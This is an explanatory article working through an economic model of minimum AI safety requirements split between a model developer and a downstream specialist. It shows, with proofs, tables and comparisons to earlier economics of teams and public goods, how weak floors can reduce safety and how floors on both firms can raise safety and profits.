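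The proof compares the developer's options with and without a weak floor, meaning one below the unregulated safety level. With the floor in place, the developer can still work as usual, the specialist will still respond as usual, and both will earn what they earned without a rule. Any other outcome in which the finished product ends up above the floor was also available without the floor, and the developer had already passed it over for something better. The floor therefore adds only outcomes in which the specialist brings the product exactly to the floor, which is minimal compliance. In all of these, the product is less safe than it would be without the rule. The floor backfires if the developer prefers any of them to working as usual, and otherwise it has no effect.

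Next, the proof finds the developer's best option among these. The product ends at θD in all of them, so the developer's revenue is always δrθD, and it does best by working as little as possible. The limit is the point at which the specialist would leave. The specialist stays as long as its share of the revenue, (1 − δ)rθD, covers the cost of closing the gap, c1(θD − β0)². Solving for β0 gives the least the developer can do:

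β0 = θD − √((1 − δ)rθD / c1)

If this comes out negative, the developer can do nothing at all. In the running example it is negative for every floor below 0.5.

The last step compares this option with working as usual. Set the floor a small distance ε below the unregulated level. By letting the product fall to the floor, the developer loses δrε in revenue, and that loss can be made as small as one likes by moving the floor closer to the unregulated level. The saving does not shrink in the same way. If the developer can drop to zero, it saves its entire safety budget, which is c0 times the square of δr/(2c0), or δ²r²/(4c0). The saving is larger than the loss whenever:

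ε < δr/(4c0)

In the running example the right-hand side is 0.125, which gives 0.375 again.

If the developer can't drop to zero without losing the specialist, it can still do less safety work than usual. In the unregulated game, the specialist's revenue is at least twice what it spends on safety, so it would rather give up some of its profit than leave. When the floor is below the unregulated level by a small enough ε, the developer therefore gains by pushing a fixed amount of extra work onto the specialist, because it saves a fixed sum and loses almost no revenue.

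The theorem's conditions rule out the cases where this argument would fail. If safety earned no revenue, neither firm would do any safety work without a rule, so safety would start at zero and couldn't fall. If the developer received no revenue, it would do no safety work, so it would have none to cut. If the specialist received no revenue, it would abandon the product rather than do any extra work.

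The theorem shows that harmful floors exist, but not how much harm they do. The proof uses a floor very close to the unregulated level, where the product loses almost no safety. When the developer can drop to zero, the simple formula above gives the lowest harmful floor. In other cases, finding it requires solving an equation of the fourth degree in the square root of θD, and Laufer and colleagues decided that the general solution would be too unwieldy to be informative. They expect the proof to go through "almost identically" for costs that grow with a higher power of the work, such as its cube.

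### Floors at or above the unregulated level

A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. Backfiring would mean that the product ended up below the unregulated level, but it would then also be below the floor, and firms in the model can't sell such a product. Laufer and colleagues make this argument in the second preprint. It requires only full compliance and doesn't depend on squared costs, the revenue share or what the developer does.

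A high floor can still drive the firms out of the market. In the running example, any floor above 2 does this. Laufer and colleagues mark these cases separately in their charts and don't count them as backfiring, because no product is left to become less safe. Whether the public would be safer without the product depends on what people would use instead, which the model leaves out.

Lawmakers cannot easily tell how high to set the floor, because the unregulated safety level differs between markets and nobody can observe it once a rule is in force. In the running example, a floor of 0.8 on the specialist raises the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.8. In the market where r is 2, customers care more about safety and the firms reach 1 without a rule. Under the same floor, the developer there would earn 0.75 by working as usual and 0.8 by doing nothing, so it does nothing, and the product's safety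 falls from 1 to 0.8. In the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues give a similar example with one developer and three specialists in different markets. A floor of 1.2 for all three makes two of the products less safe, and the total safety of the three is lower than with no rule.

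## How far the result extends: performance, prices and bargaining

A clinic that buys software for summarising notes wants it to be accurate and quick as well as safe. Firms therefore divide their budgets between safety and performance, and work on one can change the cost of the other. In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that weak safety floors can still backfire when the model includes performance, if each firm would do some work on both safety and performance without a law.

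### Two qualities and the cross-term

The product now has a performance level α as well as a safety level β. The developer raises both from zero, and the specialist then raises them further, to α₁ and β₁. Revenue is r_α·α₁ + r_β·β₁, where the prices r_α and r_β are what the product earns per unit of performance and safety. The firms divide the revenue as before, and the law still sets minimum levels only for safety.

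A firm that adds α of performance and β of safety pays:

pα² + 2xαβ + sβ²

Each firm has its own direct costs of performance (p) and safety (s), and its own cross-term (x). In the paper's notation, these are cαα, cββ and cαβ.

If x is zero, the game is *separable*, and work on safety doesn't change the cost of performance. If x is negative, safety and performance are *complementary*, and work on one reduces the cost of the other. For example, a medical software company that corrects errors in its training notes might get summaries that are both more accurate and less likely to omit an allergy. If x is positive, safety and performance are *interfering*. A filter that blocks doubtful sentences will also block some correct ones, so the company has to spend more to get the same performance.

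If both direct costs are 1 and a firm adds 0.25 of each quality, it pays 0.125 when the game is separable, 0.1875 when x is 0.5, and 0.0625 when x is −0.5.

In the separable game with all costs and prices at 1 and an equal split of revenue, the safety figures from the running example carry over. But the specialist now also makes a profit of 0.1875 on performance, which it would lose by leaving the market. The developer can therefore avoid doing any safety work until the floor reaches 0.75, whereas in the safety-only game it had to resume some once the floor passed 0.5 to keep the specialist in the market.

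The next table shows the effect of the cross-term, calculated from the formulas in the PNAS paper. Both firms have the same cross-term, and everything else is as in the separable game.

| Cross-term (x) | Safety with no floor | Performance with no floor | Floors on the specialist that backfire | Performance just above the lowest of these floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 |
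| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 to 0.333 | 0.375 |

The harmful floors begin at three quarters of the unregulated level in every row, so the largest fall in safety is always about 25%. In the interfering case, performance rises when safety falls, because a developer that has stopped safety work adds more to performance than the overloaded specialist cuts. In the complementary case, performance falls along with safety, so a weak floor can leave buyers with a product that is both less safe and less useful.

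### The general theorem

The theorem in the PNAS paper covers every game of this kind in which each firm's cross-term is below the smallest of three bounds:

x < √(ps)

x < p·rβ/rα

x < s·rα/rβ

In any game that meets the theorem's conditions, some weak safety floor on the specialist alone backfires. The bounds don't depend on the revenue share, so the theorem holds for any split that gives both firms some revenue. Complementary and separable games always qualify because their bounds are positive, and only games with interference can fall outside the theorem.

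The first bound means that a firm saves money by mixing the two kinds of work. If both direct costs are 1, then one unit of performance costs 1 and half a unit of each quality costs 0.5 + 0.5x, so mixing is cheaper when x is below 1.

The second bound ensures that safety is worth starting. A firm doing only performance work would stop at the point where a little more would cost as much as it earns. Adding a first small amount of safety then has almost no direct cost, but it makes the performance work more expensive, at a rate of rα·x/p times the firm's revenue share. The added safety earns rβ times the same share. The share cancels out, so the firm begins safety work only if rβ is greater than rα·x/p, which is the second bound rearranged. The third bound is the same condition with performance and safety swapped, and it ensures that a firm already working on safety also finds performance worth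 starting.

The first bound is redundant. The other two multiply to ps, so the smaller of them is at most √(ps), and any cross-term below both is also below the first.

Together, the bounds guarantee that both firms would work on both qualities without a law. Laufer and colleagues use the same condition for backfiring, and a small cut by the developer shows why this condition is suitable. If the floor is a small distance ε below the unregulated level, the developer can reduce its own safety work by 2ε, and the specialist must make up half of the cut to bring the product exactly to the floor. In the separable example with ε at 0.01, the developer drops from 0.25 to 0.23 and the product from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0096 in costs.

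A positive cross-term adds another loss for the developer. Because the specialist is doing more safety work than it would choose, its performance work costs more, so it does less of it, and the developer loses its share of the revenue that work would have earned. The developer still gains overall if rβ is greater than rα·x/p, calculated with the specialist's costs, which is the second bound again. Its incentive to shift safety work onto the specialist therefore depends on how much performance the specialist would give up.

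The printed theorem appears to contain a misprint. In both the PNAS paper and the second preprint, the harmful floor is θD = β0 − ε, just below the safety level that the *developer* reaches without a rule. In the running example that would be just under 0.25, about half of current practice. Such a floor changes nothing, because the specialist adds 0.25 by itself even to a model with no safety. The floor has to be just below β1, the safety level of the finished product. In the second preprint's proof, Laufer and colleagues place it "arbitrarily close" to β1, and in the PNAS proof outline they also look for a floor below β1.

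### When safety earns little

The second bound depends on what buyers pay for safety. Suppose the direct costs and the price of performance are all 1. The theorem then covers any cross-term below 1 if the price of safety is also 1, but only cross-terms below 0.2 if that price is 0.2.

With that lower price and no interference, the product reaches a safety level of 0.1 without a rule, and floors between 0.075 and 0.1 backfire. If the cross-term is 0.1, the unregulated level is about 0.05. At 0.2 it is zero, since even the first bit of safety costs more in lost performance than it earns. There is then no safety for a floor to reduce, and any floor that the firms can afford to meet makes the product safer. (A very high price for safety also tightens the limit. If safety earns 2, the cross-term must be below 0.5, because above that the firms neglect performance instead.)

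Low floors are most dangerous in markets where customers already reward safety well, which a lawmaker might reasonably have thought the least risky place to start. A floor of 0.4 on the specialist lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4 when buyers value safety as much as performance. When safety earns 0.2 and the game is separable, the same floor raises safety from 0.1 to 0.4. The effect of a low floor therefore depends heavily on whether AI buyers do pay for safety, which the model takes as given.

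If buyers pay nothing for safety, firms usually provide none without regulation, so a floor can't reduce it. The exception is a complementary game, where a firm may do safety work because it makes performance cheaper. With a cross-term of −0.5 and a safety price of zero, the formulas still give an unregulated level of 0.333, and floors between 0.25 and 0.333 backfire. The theorem doesn't formally cover this case because it requires both prices to be positive.

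The first preprint has charts for a very high cross-term. Without a rule, both firms work only on performance. With a floor on either the developer or the specialist alone, the firm under the floor does the safety work and the other does the performance work. Laufer and colleagues call this a "divide-and-conquer effect". Splitting the work spares both firms the extra cost of combining safety and performance.

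### The simulations

The theorem proves that at least one harmful floor exists, and computer simulations show where such floors lie. The simulations involve no randomness. For each pair of floors, the program lists the few choices that could give a firm its highest profit, including walking away, and picks the best one that the law and the other firm's participation allow.

The largest run solves the separable game for 105,651 pairs of floors, with costs and prices of 1 and an equal revenue split. The floors rise in steps of 0.005, up to 2.5 for the specialist. The PNAS paper gives 1.25 as the developer's highest floor, but the number of pairs matches a range up to 1.5.

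The harmful pairs of floors occupy a small region of the resulting map, which is widest where the developer has no floor. By the formulas, a developer floor of 0.1 raises the lowest harmful floor on the specialist from 0.375 to 0.395, and a developer floor of 0.2 raises it to 0.455. The region disappears when the developer's floor reaches 0.25, the level the developer chooses anyway. A low floor for the developer therefore removes only a little of the danger. In another region of the map, floors on both firms raise both profits.

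Fewer than 1% of the pairs backfire, but that percentage means little because the map extends to floors five times as high as the unregulated level. A smaller map would give a larger percentage. A legislator who sets a floor slightly below current practice is much more likely to end up with a pair that backfires than one who picks a floor at random.

In the first preprint's example with three specialists, a shared floor makes two of the three products less safe. In the PNAS version of the example, a shared floor makes all three less safe, while a floor on the developer alone makes each slightly safer.

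The theorem covers only one specialist, but having more can make the problem worse. The developer pays for its safety work once and earns revenue from it in every market. With three identical specialists and the costs and prices of the running example, the developer would reach a safety level of 0.75 without a rule, and each product would reach 1. The developer does three quarters of the safety work on each product, up from half with one specialist. Floors on the specialists backfire from 0.625 upwards, so safety can fall by as much as 37.5%, compared with 25% with one specialist.

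### Could the firms bargain the problem away?

These results assume that the revenue share stays fixed when the law changes. But a developer and a specialist who both know about a new floor might renegotiate the split in a way that gives the developer a reason to keep working.

To test this, Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose δ after the regulator announces the floors and before either firm does any work. They tried three bargaining rules. A *utilitarian* bargain maximizes the firms' combined profit, a *Nash* bargain maximizes the product of their profits, and an *egalitarian* bargain maximizes the profit of whichever firm earns less. They solved the separable game for 98 revenue shares and 507 pairs of floors, a total of 49,686 games, and report harmful floors under all three bargains.

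The objection is still partly right, as the safety-only example shows. With a floor of 0.4 and an equal split, the developer stops work and the firms together earn 0.24. If they cut the developer's share to just under 40%, the developer no longer gains by stopping. It brings safety to almost 0.2, and the specialist raises it to 0.5, the same level as without a rule. The combined profit is about 0.37, close to the 0.375 they would earn without a rule. Firms that care about their joint profit would make this deal, so the floor would do no harm.

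The same remedy costs too much when the floor is 0.49, because the developer's share would have to fall below 4% and the specialist would do nearly all the safety work. In the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues find that a utilitarian bargain instead gives the developer 87.75% of the revenue. The specialist then can't afford to do more than half of the safety work, so the developer has to do the other half. Each contributes 0.245, which brings the product's safety to 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The combined profit is just under 0.37.

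That bargain leaves the specialist with no profit, so a real specialist would refuse it unless the developer paid it something on the side. The other two bargains protect the specialist's profit. At the same floor, both give the developer about a quarter of the revenue. The developer does no safety work, each firm earns about 0.125, and the product again ends up at 0.49. The split is fairer, but the firms' combined profit is a third lower.

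In the safety-only example, bargaining narrows the range of harmful floors but doesn't eliminate it. The range starts at about 0.43 under the egalitarian bargain, 0.44 under the utilitarian and 0.47 under the Nash, compared with 0.375 without bargaining. The largest possible fall in safety is between 7% and 14%, down from 25%. This fits the PNAS paper's description of the effects in these simulations as "modest".

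The evidence on the utilitarian bargain conflicts slightly. In a caption to another chart in the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues write that backfiring is visible under the other two bargains but not this one. The chart may miss the effect because the specialist's floor moved in steps of 0.05. With performance included, the harmful range under a utilitarian bargain runs from about 0.46 to 0.5, so the program would have tested 0.45 and 0.5 but nothing in between. The worked case at 0.49 falls inside that range and is better evidence that the effect survives.

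The firms in these games can bargain only over a percentage of revenue. A legally enforceable contract requiring the developer to deliver a model with a safety level of 0.25 would stop it from cutting back. So would a merger, since a single owner has nobody to shift the work onto. The authors leave other kinds of contract to later research, so their reply to the objection covers only deals about how to split revenue.

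### Costs and revenues without a proof

The theorem requires costs that grow with the square of the work and revenue that rises linearly with safety and performance. In the introduction to the PNAS paper, the authors write that their results "suggest" backfiring in games with other cost and revenue functions. They have not proved it for two-quality games with other polynomial costs, such as cubic ones, or with exponential costs. Nor have they proved it for revenue that levels off, as it would if buyers cared less about each further improvement. They think a proof may be possible for any game in which costs rise ever faster and revenue ever more slowly, with some conditions on the slopes.

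There is some reason to expect the result to hold for steeper cost curves too. The argument about a small cut relies mainly on the developer having stopped where a little more safety would cost as much as it earns. If the developer then cuts its safety work by twice as much as the product's safety falls, it saves about twice what it loses, whether the cost curve is quadratic or steeper. But the argument requires safety work that the developer can reduce by small amounts. Some safety work isn't divisible in this way, such as an outside evaluation that a developer either commissions or doesn't. Whether a weak floor would lead it to drop the evaluation depends on the actual costs and earnings.

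## Rules on both firms as a way to secure cooperation

Laufer and colleagues' second main finding is that suitable floors on both firms make the product safer and leave each firm with a higher profit than it would earn without a rule, even though a floor only takes options away. In the safety-only running example, when there is no rule, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, the product reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

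### A floor on the developer alone

A minimum safety requirement on the developer alone never backfires. If the law requires the developer's model to reach a safety level of 0.5 and requires nothing more of the specialist, the specialist still adds its usual 0.25 and the product reaches 0.75.

The developer pays for the improvement. Its profit falls to 0.125, while the specialist's rises to 0.3125.

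The specialist gains more than the developer loses, so it could afford to compensate the developer. If the developer's revenue share rose from 50% to 65%, the developer would earn about 0.189 and the specialist about 0.206, both slightly more than with no rule. But with only 35% of the revenue, the specialist would do less safety work, and the product's safety would reach 0.675 instead of 0.75.

With an equal split, the developer leaves the market once its floor passes about 0.683. The finished product's safety can therefore reach at most about 0.933 under a rule on the developer alone. In the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues remark that regulating only the developer can fail to achieve the highest levels of safety. Exceeding that limit requires the specialist to do more as well.

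### Adding a floor for the specialist

In the first preprint's worked example, Laufer and colleagues keep the developer's floor at 0.5 and set a floor of 1 for the finished product. The specialist now has to add 0.5. The product earns 1, each firm receives 0.5 and each spends 0.25. Compared with having no rule, the product is twice as safe and each firm's profit is a third higher, at 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

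The next table compares this pair of floors with the other kinds of rule. The figures follow from the formulas in the first preprint.

| Rule | Developer's level (β0) | Specialist adds | Finished product (β1) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Developer only, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.4375 |
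| Specialist only, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Specialist only, 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 | 0.414 |
| Both firms, 0.1 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.1025 | 0.3175 |
| Both firms, 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each firm does best under a rule that binds only the other. The developer's first choice is a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, and the specialist's is a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone. Imposing both floors together is each firm's second choice, and it is the only rule in the table that leaves both firms better off than having no rule.

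A floor of 1 on the specialist alone makes the product as safe as floors on both firms do. But when the developer also has a floor, the firms split the work evenly, which reduces the total cost from 0.586 to 0.5 and leaves the specialist with a profit.

The highest combined profit possible in this example is 0.5. If one company owned both firms, it would keep all the revenue from each improvement, so it would keep improving safety at each stage until another unit cost as much as it earned. It would reach that point after 0.5 of work at each stage. In the simulations with performance included, Laufer and colleagues also find that the firms' combined profit is highest with floors of 0.5 and 1.

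### A promise that neither firm can rely on

If both firms would earn more by doing more safety work, it seems strange that they need a law to make them do it. In the PNAS paper, Laufer and colleagues imagine the two firms agreeing before the game that each will do a little extra. The table below shows how such an agreement would work out in the running example if each firm promised to add 0.5 instead of 0.25. Each cell gives the developer's profit and then the specialist's.

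| | Specialist adds 0.25 | Specialist adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds 0.25 | 0.1875 and 0.1875 | 0.3125 and 0.125 |
| Developer adds 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.3125 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Once the developer has delivered a model at 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by breaking it. As in the toy game about clinical software, the developer foresees this, so it delivers a model at only 0.25.

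This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the usual version, the specialist sees the developer's choice before making its own, but it still earns more by adding only 0.25, whatever the developer chose.

A floor of 0.5 on the developer alone puts the firms in the bottom left cell of the table. The law makes the developer keep the bargain but lets the specialist break it.

Floors on both firms act as a *commitment device*, which binds a party in advance to an action it would otherwise abandon. Each firm needs the floor on the other as protection. The floor of 1 on the finished product makes the specialist do its half once it has a model at 0.5. That floor alone would let the developer drop to 0.293 and leave the rest to the specialist, but the floor of 0.5 on the model prevents this.

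Laufer and colleagues add that the two firms would be willing to pay up to their joint gain from such a device. In the running example, that gain is 0.125, or $1.25 million if one unit of money is $10 million.

### The theorem on mutual gain

The first preprint has a proof that covers every safety-only game with squared costs in which both firms receive some of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues set the developer's floor a small amount ε above the level it reaches without a rule, and the product's floor 2ε above the unregulated level. Each firm then has to do ε more than usual. Compared with having no rule, their profits change by:

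Developer: δrε − c0ε²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rε − c1ε²

Both changes are positive when ε is small. Without a rule, each firm stops where a little more work would cost as much as it brought in, so a firm's own extra ε adds about as much to its revenue as to its costs. The firm also gets a share of the revenue from the other firm's extra ε without bearing the cost. As ε grows, the squared terms eventually outweigh this gain.

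In the running example, setting ε to 0.25 gives the floors of 0.5 and 1 and raises each firm's profit by 0.0625, the largest equal gain available. The gain falls back to zero when ε reaches 0.5.

The PNAS theorem extends the result to games with performance as well as safety. It uses the same floors and the same three bounds as the theorem on backfiring, but the bounds apply in both directions. If the smallest bound is 0.2, each firm's cross-term must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The backfiring theorem has no lower limit, so it covers games in which safety and performance strongly help each other, while this theorem may not cover them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is because, when firms already have good market reasons to work on both qualities together, requiring more safety work from each may not raise their profits, and sharing revenue may be all the cooperation they need.

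That explanation is doubtful, because the lower limit seems to come from the way they wrote the proof. In the second preprint, Laufer and colleagues calculate the cost of the developer's extra work as if it were starting from zero. This leaves out most of the cost, since the developer is already some way up its cost curve. With the missing part included, the developer's gain for a small ε is about:

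δε(rβ − rα·x/p)

Here x is the specialist's cross-term and p is its direct cost of performance. The specialist's gain has the same form, with 1 − δ in place of δ and the developer's costs in place of the specialist's. The theorem still holds after the correction. But a negative cross-term makes both gains larger, so both firms should benefit in strongly complementary games too.

In a worked case that supports this, the direct costs and the price of performance are 1, the price of safety is 0.2, and both cross-terms are −0.5, well outside the theorem's range of −0.2 to 0.2. With an equal split and an ε of 0.1, the product's safety rises from 0.467 to 0.667, its performance from 0.733 to 0.833, and each firm's profit from 0.31 to 0.3375.

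Buyers don't always get better performance along with the added safety. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that well-calibrated rules on both firms raised safety and performance "in some settings". The formulas imply that these are the complementary settings. When the cross-term is zero, the floors don't change performance. When it is 0.5 and all direct costs and prices are 1, an ε of 0.1 raises safety from 0.333 to 0.533 but lowers performance from 0.333 to 0.233. Each firm's profit still rises, from 0.25 to 0.2675.

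### Pairs of floors that fail

Safety rules can backfire even when they bind both firms. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the finished product, the developer earns 0.1875 if it keeps its work at the usual 0.25. It earns 0.215 if it cuts its work to 0.1 and leaves the specialist to bring the product up to 0.45. The product then ends up less safe than it would be with no rule, even though both firms comply.

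In the running example, the lowest harmful floor on the specialist is 0.375 + 2θG², where θG is the floor on the developer. Because θG is squared, a developer floor of 0.1 reduces the largest possible fall in safety only from 25% to 21%, while one of 0.2 reduces it to 9%. A floor of 0.25, the developer's usual level, removes the danger.

That suggests a cautious policy of requiring developers to keep doing what they already do. In the model, such a rule leaves nobody worse off and makes any weak floor on the specialist harmless. But the regulator would have to know what developers already do, and if it underestimated that, part of the harmful range would remain.

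High floors can also fail by dividing the work too unevenly for both firms to gain. When the product's floor is 1, both firms gain only if the developer's floor is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Below that range the specialist earns less than it would with no rule, and above it the developer does. The range is never wider than 0.125, whatever the product's floor, so a lawmaker who wants both firms to welcome a rule has to divide the work quite precisely. Raising safety takes less precision, since the product's safety still reaches 1 if the developer's floor is 0.4 or 0.6.

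### Why the firms might not need a law

Floors on both firms work only if someone can measure the safety of both the developer's model and the finished product. If an inspector can do this, perhaps an expert witness in court could too. The firms could then write the same two floors into a contract, with damages for whichever firm fell short, and each would earn 0.25 without legislation.

The firms also wouldn't agree to drop such a contract after the developer had done its part. With the model at 0.5, the firms together earn 0.5 if the specialist raises it to 1, and 0.4375 if the specialist stops at 0.75. The specialist would gain 0.0625 by stopping early and the developer would lose 0.125, so the specialist couldn't pay the developer enough to end the contract.

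Laufer and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that their result on mutual gain can be read as showing that linear contracts, which pay each firm a fixed percentage of revenue, are "suboptimal in our setting". They treat the floors as a richer kind of contract. The finding therefore shows that suitable regulation can beat simple revenue sharing, but not that it beats the best contract the firms could write.

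A different fee can do some of the work even if no court can measure safety. Suppose the specialist keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee, which the firms negotiate after the specialist has examined the model, splitting the remaining gains equally. The specialist now adds 0.5, because it keeps everything its extra work earns. The developer still stops at 0.25, because a safer model brings a higher fee. The product reaches 0.75 with no rule, the developer earns 0.1875 as before, and the specialist earns 0.25. (If the firms fixed the fee before the developer started work, the developer would have no reason to do any safety work.)

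In the running example, a weak floor on the specialist never backfires under this arrangement. If the developer cuts its work, the specialist faces higher compliance costs, so it agrees only to a smaller fee. Under a fixed percentage of revenue, the developer bears none of those costs.

This helps explain why two models give different results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes one model provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over its fee. Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses squared costs and doesn't include competition and bargaining directly. But backfiring also disappears in the flat-fee example, which has squared costs and no competition,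 so how the developer gets paid may matter more than squared costs or the lack of competition.

A law might still do better than private contracts for practical reasons. A developer may supply thousands of specialists, and one official inspection of its AI model could replace thousands of separate checks. A small company may also hesitate to sue a supplier it depends on. The paper's model includes neither problem and assumes that enforcement costs nothing. But the firms' own payoffs also limit what a contract can achieve, because they would never agree to more safety than suits the two of them.

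### The firms' best floor and the public's

In the running example, the firms' combined profit is highest when the product's safety floor is 1, but safety can go much higher before the firms leave the market. The next table shows what happens when the regulator raises both floors and always makes each firm do half of the safety work.

| Developer's floor (θG) | Finished product's floor (θD) | Each firm's profit |
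|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.1875 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.2275 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Floors of 0.75 and 1.5 make the product three times as safe as it would be with no rule and leave each firm's earnings unchanged. If a regulator asked the firms for advice, they would say that the right level for the product is 1, which is true from their point of view.

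The firms' profits don't account for harm the product might do to people who don't buy it. If each unit of safety also spared these people harm worth half the revenue it earns, a product floor of 1.5 would be best for the firms and these people together. If the harm spared were worth as much as the revenue, the best floor would be 2, where the firms make no profit. The model doesn't include a figure for this harm or for what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, so it can't identify the best floor for the public. A rule that raises both firms' profits may still set the floor far too low.

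The gap could be widest where buyers care least about safety. If each unit of safety earned 0.2 instead of 1, the firms would prefer a floor of only 0.2 for the product. With the work split equally, both would earn less under a floor above 0.3 than with no rule. The harm to other people might still be as great as in a market where buyers pay well for safety.

Tsoy separates these two goals by calculating one level of safety spending that is best for the industry's profit and another that is best for market welfare, a measure centered on economic outcomes. Minimum safety levels for the provider or the firms it supplies also raise safety in that model, but strict ones reduce profits, which might slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also finds that competition generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profit, while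 the provider may spend too little. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, both firms spend less than is best for the industry's profit, which is why minimums for both can bring in enough to cover their cost. If competing downstream firms already spend too much, a minimum that made them spend more would raise safety but reduce the industry's profit.

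## Similar effects in economics

The model combines two problems that economists had studied long before AI laws existed. People who share the proceeds of joint work do too little of it, and people who move first leave work for whoever comes next. Comparing the model with older research helps separate the assumptions that make weak rules backfire from those that only affect how much they backfire.

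### Teams that share what they earn

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains why the two firms stop too early when there is no floor. Each member of a team bears the full cost of their extra effort but receives only part of the extra proceeds. Holmström proved that no rule for sharing the proceeds solves this problem if the team always shares all of them. In the running example, each firm gets half the revenue, so the product stops at 0.5, although the firms' combined earnings would be highest at 1.

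Holmström's remedy is to make the whole team lose its pay if it misses a target. A floor of 1 on the finished product creates much the same threat, since neither firm earns anything from a product it can't sell. If the two firms chose their work at the same time, an even split would be stable, because a developer that did less than 0.5 would lose all its revenue. But in the AI model the developer moves first. It stops at 0.293, and the specialist does the rest because it still breaks even. Holmström's paper therefore explains the low level of safety without regulation and the gains from binding both firms, but whether a weak rule backfires also depends on the order of moves.

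### The first contributor

A public good benefits everyone, including people who contributed nothing to it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good, using a model Varian published in 1994. In the model, two people put in effort one after the other. Every unit of effort costs the same, but each adds less than the last to the chance that the system works. The second person therefore has a target for total effort, and adds only enough to the first person's effort to reach it.

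Suppose the chance that a system works is the square root of the total effort two people put in, and effort costs 1 per unit. A working system is worth 1.6 to the first person and 1 to the second. Alone, the first person would put in 0.64, for an 80% chance of success and a net gain of 0.64, and the second would put in 0.25, for a 50% chance. If the first person chooses first, they do nothing and leave the work to the second, because this gains them 0.8 instead of 0.64. The system then works half the time. If both chose at the same time, the first person would do all the work and the system would work 80% of the time. Varian proves that choosing in turn never makes such a system more reliable than choosing at the same time, and often makes it less reliable.

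In experiments, people exploit each other somewhat less thoroughly than the theory predicts. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, had pairs of people play this kind of game. In one version, total contributions were lower when the players took turns, as the theory predicts, but the first movers didn't gain the advantage it predicts. Some people may refuse to pay for a partner who gave nothing, even if refusing costs them money. A specialist could do the same by abandoning the product, though a company seems less likely than a laboratory volunteer to turn down a small profit out of resentment.

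This free riding requires that one person's effort can replace the other's. Varian also considers a "weakest link" system, which is only as reliable as the less careful person makes it. The first mover in such a system gains nothing by leaving work to the second, who will at most match the first person's effort. If AI safety were like this, a specialist could not repair a careless developer's model, and the developer's own work would have to meet the floor set for the product. Laufer and colleagues instead assume that the two firms' safety work adds up.

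### When extra safety is worth less and less

In Varian's model, the second person makes up the shortfall without any law, because an unreliable system gives that person more reason to work on it. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises linearly, so the specialist adds the same amount regardless of what the developer did and makes up a shortfall only when a floor requires it.

Buyers may well care more about the first improvements in safety than about later ones. The next table shows what happens if each further unit of safety earns less than the one before. Costs and the equal split are the same as in the running example, but revenue is now aβ1 − kβ1²/2. The number k sets how quickly the value of extra safety falls, and a is adjusted to keep the unregulated level at 0.5.

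| k | Part of a small cut that the specialist makes up without a law | Developer's level with no floor | Floors on the specialist that backfire | Largest fall in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | None | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | A fifth | 0.222 | 0.414 to 0.5 | 17% |
| 4 | Half | 0.167 | 0.461 to 0.5 | 8% |
| 12 | Three quarters | 0.1 | 0.488 to 0.5 | 2% |

Backfiring occurs in every row, but it shrinks as k rises, because the developer already free rides more before there is any law and has less work left to withdraw when a floor is introduced. A floor just below 0.5 still costs the developer almost no revenue and lets it save everything it was spending.

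The fall can still be large in a market where the first mover does most of the work. In the computer example, suppose a working system is worth only 0.6 to the second person. That person's target is now so low that the first person does better by doing all the work, and the system works 80% of the time. If a law makes the second person responsible for reaching at least 50%, the first person stops working, because that raises their gain from 0.64 to 0.8. The second person complies because doing so still leaves a gain of 0.05, and reliability falls from 80% to 50%.

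Backfiring is therefore possible without the straight line, which makes the calculation easier and, in the cases in the table, the effect larger. How far the result applies to a real market depends on how much safety work developers do without a law and how much specialists already do to make up for a careless developer. If specialists already make up most of any shortfall, a weak floor changes little.

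### Public spending and private gifts

In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Bergstrom, Blume and Varian show that if a government taxes donors and spends the money on the charity they support, each donor may cut their gift by exactly the amount of the tax, leaving the charity with the same total as before. This holds as long as nobody's tax exceeds what they were giving.

In that result, public money replaces private money one for one, so the total stays the same. In the AI model the total falls, because the law guarantees a final level of safety rather than adding a fixed amount to what the developer does. Under a floor of 0.4, a developer that does 0.1 of safety work gets the same finished product as one that does none, so the money it spends on that work is wasted.

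A rule about the specialist's own contribution would work differently. If the law made the specialist add at least 0.35, regardless of the level it received from the developer, the developer would still gain from each unit of its own work. The developer would stay at 0.25, and the product would reach 0.6. But an inspector would then have to measure the developer's model as well as the product.

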